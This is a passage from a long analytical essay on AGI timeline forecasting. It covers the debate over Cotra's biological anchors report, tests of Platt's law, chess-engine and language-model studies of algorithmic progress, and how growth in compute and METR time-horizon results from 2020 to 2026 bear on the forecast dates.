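Yudkowsky had been claiming both that Cotra's estimate was nearly uninformative and that it was predictably too high, and he had the OpenPhil character point out that these claims are hard to reconcile. If the method in Cotra's report would work for roughly the compute she estimated, her estimate is an upper bound. Yudkowsky can then fairly say that methods that need less compute will make it too high, but he can't call it uninformative. If the method wouldn't work at all, the estimate is uninformative, but he can't know that it is too high, because whatever does work might need more compute.

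Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice to that" and revised his position. He now claimed that the report gave very little information about when AGI would arrive and, separately, that its dates were too late according to his own understanding of AI. The second claim now depended on beliefs about AI that he had not turned into a forecast, rather than on any flaw in the report. He refused to name a median year because he thought naming years was harmful and feared that any number he gave would be worse than his intuition. He said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050".

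The OpenPhil character also objected that the same reasoning could have been used on Moravec in 1988, to argue that engineers would find something more efficient than the brain and so AGI should come before the date his hardware estimate implied. Alexander also noticed this problem, writing that earlier forecasts had mostly been too early, while Yudkowsky was predicting that this one would be too late. Yudkowsky said he gave the criticism some weight, and recalled wearing a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" to a science fiction convention as a teenager.

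Karnofsky was also less sure that a new method was coming. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. Methods may have changed more often before 2012, but he thought that was probably because none was getting very far. He thought a completely new approach by 2040 was quite possible, but saw no reason to be confident of one.

### How much a distant upper bound is worth

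Readers of Karnofsky's reply debated whether an enormous upper bound, such as the computation used by all of evolution, is useful for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 10^23 FLOP is too little for AGI and 10^43 is enough. It seems reasonable to give each of the 20 factors of ten between them a 5% chance of containing the true requirement. If the upper bound were 10^63, each would get only 2.5%. Lowering the bound to 10^43 would therefore double the chance of success over the next factor of ten, even though nobody will be able to reach 10^43 FLOP for a long time.

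One reader objected that 10^43 is a limit for people who imitate evolution. The reader argued that it gives no reason to expect a neural network to succeed at 10^25 or 10^30, because the number of worms that have ever lived doesn't affect how well neural networks work. The calculation's defender replied that in ordinary computing, a very slow solution to a problem is often a sign that a much faster one exists.

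The even spread is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else. But by 2021 people knew a good deal about neural networks, and that evidence deserved much more weight than an estimate of the total computation done by evolution.

### Does doubt make the date later?

Yudkowsky had recently met someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he wouldn't move his dates towards Open Philanthropy's in case he was wrong. He based a character called Humbali on this complaint. Humbali argues that someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra did, and so is more confident than she was. Humbali concludes that a less confident person should spread the probability out, which would make the median later.

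Yudkowsky answered with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It spreads probability far more widely than Cotra's, but it implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim. Readers who took up his challenge to find the flaw in Humbali's argument added that a probability distribution already includes its author's doubts. Someone who discovers a mistake in their reasoning should go back to what they believed before the mistake, which might be an earlier date.

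He was right on this point. Doubts about his forecast were a reason to look at his evidence more carefully, but they did not make Cotra's date more likely.

### Platt's law

In his most mocking argument, Yudkowsky suggested that forecasters chose thirty years because it sounded reasonable to them. Charles Platt, a science fiction writer, had observed that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, mentioned the observation in a 1993 speech whose summary predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Cotra's 2020 report gave a rounded median of 2050, also thirty years away. When OpenPhil brings up the assumption about algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable number had produced such a neat answer.

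Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, tested the law on a collection of past predictions that AI Impacts had assembled. He drew the line

predicted year = year of the forecast + 30

through the data and judged that the law held up well for something half meant as a joke. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought a line fitted to the data would have put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years out. Barnett fitted one and found that Karnofsky was right. He then left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, because a few extreme values can pull a fitted line a long way. The law looked better after that, with a median forecast 25 years ahead. But removing the latest predictions was bound to bring the median closer, so this second test doesn't prove much.

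Individual forecasters fit Platt's law loosely. Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999, whereas under the law it would have moved. In 2009, the average of Legg's forecast was 19 years away. Karnofsky's median was about forty years, and he knew people who had read Cotra's report and settled on fifteen or less.

Alexander changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to see how easily the date moved. He altered the weights on the anchors, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth and slower improvement in chips, but faster progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which is some evidence against the date depending on one convenient choice. But the faster algorithms made the date earlier while the lower spending and slower chips made it later, so his changes partly cancelled out. Someone who wanted a particular date could choose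 changes that all moved it in the same direction.

A forecast can match Platt's law exactly and still be right. If people say "thirty years" every year, the ones who say it thirty years before AGI will be right. Karnofsky thought "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades, whether AGI came around 2060, as he expected, or sooner, as Yudkowsky expected.

Karnofsky made the same case for Moravec. If the 1988 book predicted transformative AI between 2010 and 2020, as critics claimed, and it arrives in 2060, the forecast was 40 to 50 years early. Karnofsky still found that impressive compared with what most people believed in 1988, that nothing of the kind was near. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, where he guessed Yudkowsky's median lay, Moravec missed by 5 to 30 years. Yudkowsky's own expectations therefore made his first example of failure look like a fairly good forecast.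 The dates Moravec actually gave in the book were later, which strengthens the point.

Doing better than people who had never thought about the question is a low standard, however, and Christiano asked for a higher one. He argued that a critic who says a method never works has to compare it with some other method. He thought forecasts based on biology had done relatively well, and that Moravec's views in 1988 were more reasonable than Yudkowsky's were ten years later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that people can usefully explain why a method is bad without having a complete replacement for it. Habryka is right, but Yudkowsky's subtitle is a claim about a track record, and Yudkowsky never set out what a good record would have been.

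### Running the model backwards

Yudkowsky also proposed testing Cotra's assumptions on the past. If better algorithms halve the compute required about every 2.7 years, then from 2006 to 2021 they reduced it by

2^(15/2.7) ≈ 50 times.

So the methods of 2006, from before deep learning, should be able to match any result of 2021 with 50 times as much compute, and play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. He thought this was obviously false. In 2006 a wider network helped very little and a deeper one didn't train properly, so nobody could have used the extra compute.

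Cotra answered in the comments that her model didn't freeze knowledge in that way. She defined the compute a task required in a given year as the amount used in the best plan that a team about the size of AlphaGo's could come up with, given as much money as it wanted and two to five years to work. The team could invent new techniques during those years, so it wouldn't be limited to the methods of 2006. She thought a good team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

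Her definition answers the literal version of Yudkowsky's test, but it makes the model harder to check, because nobody can go back to 2006 and give a team unlimited money to see what it would have discovered.

### What the chess programs showed

Chess offers a cleaner test, because old programs still run and players have a common measure of strength. Several months before the essay appeared, a conversation with Shulman led Christiano to offer prizes of up to $10,000 for the right experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. To separate them, he proposed two matches. In the first, a modern program and an old one play on the old program's hardware, and the experimenter reduces the modern program's compute until they are evenly matched.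 In the second, they play on modern hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's compute instead.

A researcher called Hippke had already run part of the experiment. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the available points. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke reported that Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, was rated about 3,400 on modern hardware and still about 3,000 with the computing power of an ordinary PC from 1997. He estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a home computer sold in 1994, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him.

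McCarthy claimed in 1976 that existing computers could do far more if people knew how to program them, and in chess he was right. But programmers also used bigger computers to find better chess software. As Christiano noted, some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from playing or studying very large numbers of games.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano used Hippke's results to compare progress in chess software with progress in hardware. His baseline was Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Someone could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute using modern software, or for well over 1,000 times less money using modern hardware. By this measure, hardware had improved much more than software over twenty years.

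If the target is the standard of play in 2015, the answer reverses, and twenty years of better software mattered more than any realistic amount of hardware. Modern software reached that standard, but the old programs couldn't, because they were built for small computers and extra compute hardly improved them beyond a certain point.

Hippke also tried the second match. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he ran Rebel, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a recent version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Measuring the gap would have taken many more games, and he had no good computer at hand. He had more success comparing versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Computers had become about eight times faster over that period, and he estimated that this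 accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement and better software for the rest. He tested only very fast games.

These results can be turned into rates like the ones in Cotra's model. A 50-fold saving in twenty years means software halved the compute required about every three and a half years, and a 32-fold saving in eight years means it did so every 1.6 years. The match with Rebel gives no rate, because Hippke didn't measure how much more compute Rebel would have needed. Both rates come from the same game, but the first is for the compute needed to match the old program's standard of play, and the second is for the compute needed to match the new program's.

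Cotra's question resembles asking how much compute old chess programs would need to reach the standard of 2015. She asked how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to do something far beyond anything they had done. That question had an answer if those methods could keep improving with more compute, but not if they stopped improving, as the old chess programs did.

Several readers of Christiano's proposal doubted that chess was a good guide to AI, because it had advanced through many small tricks, whereas other problems had gone from impossible to easy after a single idea. One reader gave the example of Go. KataGo, a neural-network program, plays better on a single ordinary processor, with only one pass through its search per move, than the old programs did on large clusters of computers. This supports what Yudkowsky said about Go. But the same reader attributed the improvement mainly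 to hardware, because the amount of training the network needed would have been infeasible twenty years earlier.

### Algorithms with a limited range

Kosoy pressed Shulman on the same point as Yudkowsky's test. She asked whether the search methods of older game programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of compute, or whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that replied with stock phrases, could ever compete with GPT-3.

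Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, accepted her examples but proposed a model in which hardware still accounts for most of the progress. In his model, each algorithm makes good use of additional compute within a certain range, above which the gains shrink quickly. On a small computer, an old algorithm and a new one perform about equally well, with a difference worth perhaps a factor of ten in compute. The new one's main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one has stopped. When hardware outgrows one algorithm, researchers find another that can use it, so performance keeps rising with compute even though no single algorithm could have sustained the whole rise.

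If Xu was right, Yudkowsky's test could fail without weakening the case for compute. The methods of 2006 couldn't have used 50 times more compute, but soon after the necessary hardware became affordable, researchers found methods that could. Moravec had believed something close to this since the 1970s, and the chess results fit it well.

Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should follow one smooth curve across completely different algorithms, since nothing in the model explains why the next algorithm should take over just where the last one stopped improving. She also thought the model undermined most of Cotra's calculation. The report put most of its weight on the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with 2020 methods. If algorithms have limited ranges, those methods might stop improving before networks reached that size, and their successors might need a very different amount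 of compute.

She granted that the model could support a looser claim. If researchers always find roughly the best available algorithm for their hardware, then they should match biology by the time they have as much compute as biology used. But this claim leaves open which biological figure to use. Computers had already passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed without producing AGI. The forecast date would be very early if based on the computation in one human lifetime, and late if based on the computation in all of evolution.

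Xu suggested converting future compute into an equivalent amount for 2020 methods, at a rate that changed fairly predictably over time. Kosoy answered that the conversion is meaningless if 2020 methods could never produce AGI. Kokotajlo said that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough even with those methods. None of them could prove this either way in 2021, because 10^35 FLOP was more than 100 billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

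### Alexander's review and the missing data

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky's most persuasive arguments were that brains and AIs use computation too differently to compare, and that progress depends on new methods that arrive unpredictably. On the other side, he was most influenced by Shulman's argument, which he summed up as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". He concluded that the report should change his mind at least a little.

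It hardly mattered to Alexander how much more, because the report's date was close to what he already believed. A survey of 352 AI experts had given a median of 2062, and forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI a decade or two earlier than that. Moving towards Yudkowsky's view was harder, since Yudkowsky had not stated his probabilities. Alexander described it as updating towards a black box with "EARLY" written on it. He also doubted that the choice would affect many decisions, because funders were ready to pay for good safety research whether it would take five years or thirty.

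Karnofsky thought the most serious objection came from a reader called greghb, who had worked on tests for language programs. greghb argued that a lack of suitable training data might delay AI more than a lack of compute. Training needs a way to score a model's answers, and researchers had no good way to score general understanding. Text from the internet might be enough to teach a model grammar but not physics.

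Kokotajlo replied that companies could buy most of the data they needed. A firm that spent $10 billion on a training run could spend another 10% to employ 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years to collect examples and build simulated environments. greghb answered that this would work for translations or labelled videos, but that nobody knew what the examples should contain for the hardest tasks.

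Karnofsky mostly agreed with greghb and said he found this objection stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had focused on. But he kept his dates, because he expected money and effort to move to data once compute was plentiful, and he thought several decades would probably be enough to solve the problem.

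## Why the 2050s date came out too late: compute, spending and algorithms, 2020 to 2026

By early 2026, Cotra's assumptions could be checked against five years of data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that estimates for AGI now mostly ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expected deep learning to fail. To explain why Cotra's date was later, he used a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared data from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, a colleague who extended her model in 2023. Crox found that effective compute was growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the two models had assumed about 3.6.

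The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020.

| Yearly growth | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Crox, 2025 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar | 1.3 | – | 1.5 |
| Physical compute in training | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | – |
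| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | – |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

### Compute and spending

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was good. She expected that year's most expensive training run to cost $1 billion and, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, to use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest real runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by then. But her model and Davidson's left out one way of getting more compute, which is to train a model for longer on the same chips.

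Her growth assumptions for the years after 2025 look too low so far. She assumed spending would double every two years and computation per dollar every two and a half, so compute would grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year. According to Epoch AI, training costs alone have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the group expects the trends to continue through 2030.

The supply of chips gives some reason to doubt that. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold each year, its share of those chips will double every year, but companies also need chips for experiments and their customers. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that growth in training compute would slow to about 3.5 times a year, or possibly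 much less.

### How faster growth moves the date

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a given requirement is

years = log(requirement / present compute) / log(yearly growth).

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Cotra's central estimate for her medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 10^11 times as much. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 11 / log10(3.6) = 19.8 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11 / log10(10.7) = 10.7 years.

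| Growth in physical compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Medium-horizon estimate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 2040 |
| 3.6 | 1.3 | 2037 |
| 2.8 | 3.0 | 2032 |
| 3.6 | 3.0 | 2031 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms brings the date forward by eight years, and correcting the one about compute brings it forward by three. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to much larger anchors.

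According to Alexander, Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave AGI in 2030. With its original settings, the public version of that model has AI able to do all economically valuable work in about 2040. Epoch AI's faster growth rates move this to late 2034, so in Davidson's model faster growth doesn't fully explain the 2030 date, although Alexander treated it as the whole explanation.

A forecast of about 2030 also requires a much lower estimate of the compute needed for AGI, around 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, compared with Davidson's 10^36. The lower estimate is based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research, and an assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. So the rate of algorithmic progress explains much of the gap between the 2050s and 2030, and a judgement about how close AI already was explains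 some of the rest.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra had started from the 16-month halving time in Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and then assumed slower progress. Even a halving every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7 times a year, would have been far too slow. In the simple calculation above, it brings the date forward only from 2040 to 2037.

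Cotra's other evidence didn't point to a rate of 3 either. Commercial programs for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved their running time on fixed hardware every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of 1.9 times a year. Christiano's summary of Katja Grace's older survey of six fields, which Cotra relied on, suggested slightly slower progress than the AlexNet study. Hernandez and Brown note that Grace called her estimates "optimistic", partly because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have adjusted the rate downwards, as Cotra did.

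Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later and larger study of the same image-recognition task, found faster progress. It used about a hundred image classifiers and estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a 2.5-fold increase each year. So Cotra's rate would have been too low even for a forecast of image recognition alone.

Alexander's explanation is that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the target. By 2019 AlexNet's score was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less compute. Similarly, the chess programs had shown faster progress when measured against a modern standard of play than against an old one.

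### Fitting a rate to 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first large estimate for the kind of AI that Cotra cared about. They collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted standard samples of text. Then they took the Chinchilla formula for prediction error and let each parameter and each token of training data become more valuable over time:

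loss = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, Y is the year in which a model appeared and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b measure progress. If a is positive, a network from a later year does as well as an older one with more parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b from better methods alone, and the compute needed for a fixed score halves every

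ln 2 / (a + b) years.

Their best estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten versions that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar answer.

At this rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have fallen 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the models' improvement in prediction to greater scale and the rest to algorithms. This partly supports forecasting from compute, since the factor Cotra forecast well contributed more than the one she got wrong.

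The 22,000 is an extrapolation, and the data show no saving even half as large. The method also has trouble separating the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger computers, because the two arrived together. It assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year, but some are well ahead of others. If those laboratories also have the most compute, the fit can attribute progress to the wrong factor. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on AI, argued that correcting for this might make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

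### Methods that work better on bigger computers

An experiment can separate the two causes by training old and new designs under the same conditions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The team also removed post-2017 improvements from the transformer to measure how much each one helped.

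Most of these improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the change from LSTM to transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving on small models, but the measured combined saving was 7.9-fold. The later improvements helped by about the same factor at every model size tested.

The transformer's own advantage grew with size. To reach a fairly high prediction error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove is p × C^(−α) for the LSTM and q × C^(−β) for the transformer, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

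(p/q)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

This factor keeps rising as C rises, though neither design has changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else they counted by about 2.6. Together, these make a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, they put the total at only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35 times a year, which is almost exactly what Cotra assumed. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, much closer to the smaller of these two scales. Hernandez and Brown may have measured slow progress because they measured it at AlexNet's scale.

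These results make it hard to speak of one rate of algorithmic progress, because correct comparisons with different baselines can give different rates. For example, a company that used the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year and multiplied its training compute by 4.1 each year would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM. Its efficiency would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so by that measure it would have made no algorithmic progress.

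Cotra's model multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and assumes that each grows independently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this formula misspecified, because algorithmic progress so far has helped more at large scales. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only to the extent that there was enough training compute to use them. If this is even partly right, a shortage of chips or money would slow both factors and delay the forecast date by more than Cotra's spreadsheet implies.

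Insight theorists can point out that the transformer, an idea from 2017, accounts for 72% of the gain in Gundlach's reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho's group had credited it with only about 20%, but their main formula gave all designs the same exponents, so it could capture little of an advantage that grows with size. A compute forecaster can reply that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017, and that most of the rest came from using it on bigger computers.

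The experiments are weak evidence for such large numbers. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

### How wide the estimates are

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence, including his own earlier paper, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thought much of the measured progress came from better training data. Developers now filter and rewrite their data heavily and train models on text that other models have written. The small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first, so this kind of saving helps a company catch up more than it helps the leader.

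| Source | What it measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | – | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown | compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | about a hundred image classifiers | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models | about 2.8 |

Recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the least compute any developer had used to match a level of ability that another had already reached. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold improvement per year, and the median was 16-fold. Ho's best guess for all training methods, including the later stages that older studies left out, was 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

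That range produces very different dates. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute reaches the medium-horizon estimate in 2031 with twofold annual algorithmic progress, and in 2027 with tenfold. With fiftyfold progress, it would have reached that estimate in early 2025, but no transformative AI followed. Cotra's rate was almost certainly too low, but Crox's corrected date matches current opinion only if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and Ho himself now prefers tenfold.

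### Later dates from Cotra and her successors

Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. She wrote that the changes came largely from thinking and talking to people "rather than updates from events in the world". A reader who pointed this out in the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten counted about five changes to the model that shortened her timelines, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho wrote in February 2026 that Cotra's latest estimate was probably in the 2030s.

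Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute AGI requires, but also accounted for the work AI systems would do before AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times more effective compute than an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. In his model, AI systems between these two levels take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further progress. Alexander reports that this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

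When Alexander wrote his review, he thought such self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects". That had changed by November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

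Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called a twofold speed-up from extra AI labour a strong reason to expect AI research to become fully automated sooner. He also saw it as evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel out such gains. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that. If many new algorithms work only at larger scales, AI researchers would still have to wait for bigger computers.

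The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, places itself in the same tradition, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces from Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg through Cotra to Davidson. In their own forecasts, the group's members have moved away from using the brain as a target. According to Alexander, they guessed the length of task that AI would have to manage before it could seriously improve itself, and settled on one that would take a human between a few weeks and a few months.

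### Tasks that take a day

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are mostly software work. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

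If a working month is 167 hours, the horizon needs another 2.6 doublings to reach it, which would take about nine months at the current rate. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little under two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that large in the horizons would shift these dates by only about four months.

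Cotra's training horizon is how long a model waits for feedback while it learns, whereas METR's hours describe the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Cotra had allowed that skills learned in short steps might carry over to long tasks, so a model that can do a day's work may still have had a training horizon of seconds. Alexander treated the two measures as the same when he wrote that her anchor based on seconds was "ruled out", because AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and had not become AGI.

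The compute developers have used is the better test of her anchors. Epoch AI estimates that physical training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would raise GPT-3's total to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Six years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year multiplies that by 729, making it equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. At 2 times a year the figure is 2 × 10^29, and at 10 times it is 3 × 10^33.

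All of these are well above 10^28, the central estimate for the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. That counts against that anchor, but not decisively, because its distribution was wide. Effective compute has already passed the short-horizon estimate of 10^31 or could reach it now, depending on the rate. It would have to pass 3 × 10^34 to test the medium-horizon estimate, and go higher to test the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

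METR's results are indirect evidence about training horizons. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, then on problems whose answers a computer can check. Models trained this way now finish some tasks that take people more than a day. That makes the long-horizon anchor less plausible than it was in 2020, when Cotra worried that learning long tasks might require equally long trials.

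The worry remains because it was always greatest for work whose results are slow to appear. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Training with rewards is harder when nobody can check an answer quickly, as when a researcher chooses a new direction and learns only years later whether it was a good one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. If transformative AI depends on messy work that is slow to judge, one of the longer training horizons could still be right.

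### Did the model tell us anything about the date?

Alexander argued that the episode was good news for forecasting, because Cotra had identified the right quantities and correcting one of them would have brought her date very close to what people expect in 2026. A sceptic could reply that if the number Cotra had researched least can move the answer by twenty years, the rest of the report did little to determine the date.

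A reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's date in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader considered this the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not dishonesty. Alexander replied that she'd had little freedom to choose, because there was only one real study of algorithmic progress to use and her other inputs were about right. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had taken more than a decade off the date while barely changing her estimate of algorithmic progress, so there must have been several defensible settings in 2020 too.

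The model left plenty of room for judgment, but this doesn't show that anyone used that room to reach a chosen date. Cotra's 2022 revision moved in the same direction as both general opinion and the evidence. She made it before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more.

The report's narrow range for growth rates is a clearer fault. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra gave probability distributions to the compute requirements but used single fixed values for how fast chips and algorithms would improve. With two more years of data, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Under the waiting-time formula, if Cotra had treated any yearly growth in effective compute between 2.5-fold and 11-fold as plausible, the medium-horizon date alone would have ranged from 2031 to 2048, even without any doubt about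 the anchor itself. Allowing for uncertainty about growth would also have raised her model's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2030, which was about 8%.

That would have made the forecast less precise but more useful. Someone planning for AI in 2020 needed to know that a date around 2030 was a real possibility and that it depended heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. They could have learned this from the spreadsheet Cotra published, and nostalgebraist noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast deserved suspicion. But the headline date was 2050, and the assumed rates stood until Crox's review replaced them with measured ones in 2025.

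## How the predictions made in 2021 came out

In 2021, Yudkowsky refused to give a date for AGI, but his essay made several claims about what AI developers would do next. Christiano was more willing to give numbers, and in a written exchange late that year he pressed Yudkowsky for predictions. He wanted them to be able to compare records after five years, which have now passed, instead of each saying that events had turned out as he expected.

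### Did GPT level off?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suspected that if someone scaled up "the exact GPT architecture" to the size of a brain, as in Cotra's calculation, its loss (prediction error) would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". The resulting model would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". He was guessing how good GPT-4 would be, since OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023.

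For five years outsiders couldn't check the claim about loss, because the leading companies kept their figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, whose group measured the scaling laws in 2020 and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

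OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who had seen these results at the end of 2025 might well have thought Yudkowsky was right.

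The curve then dropped sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November.

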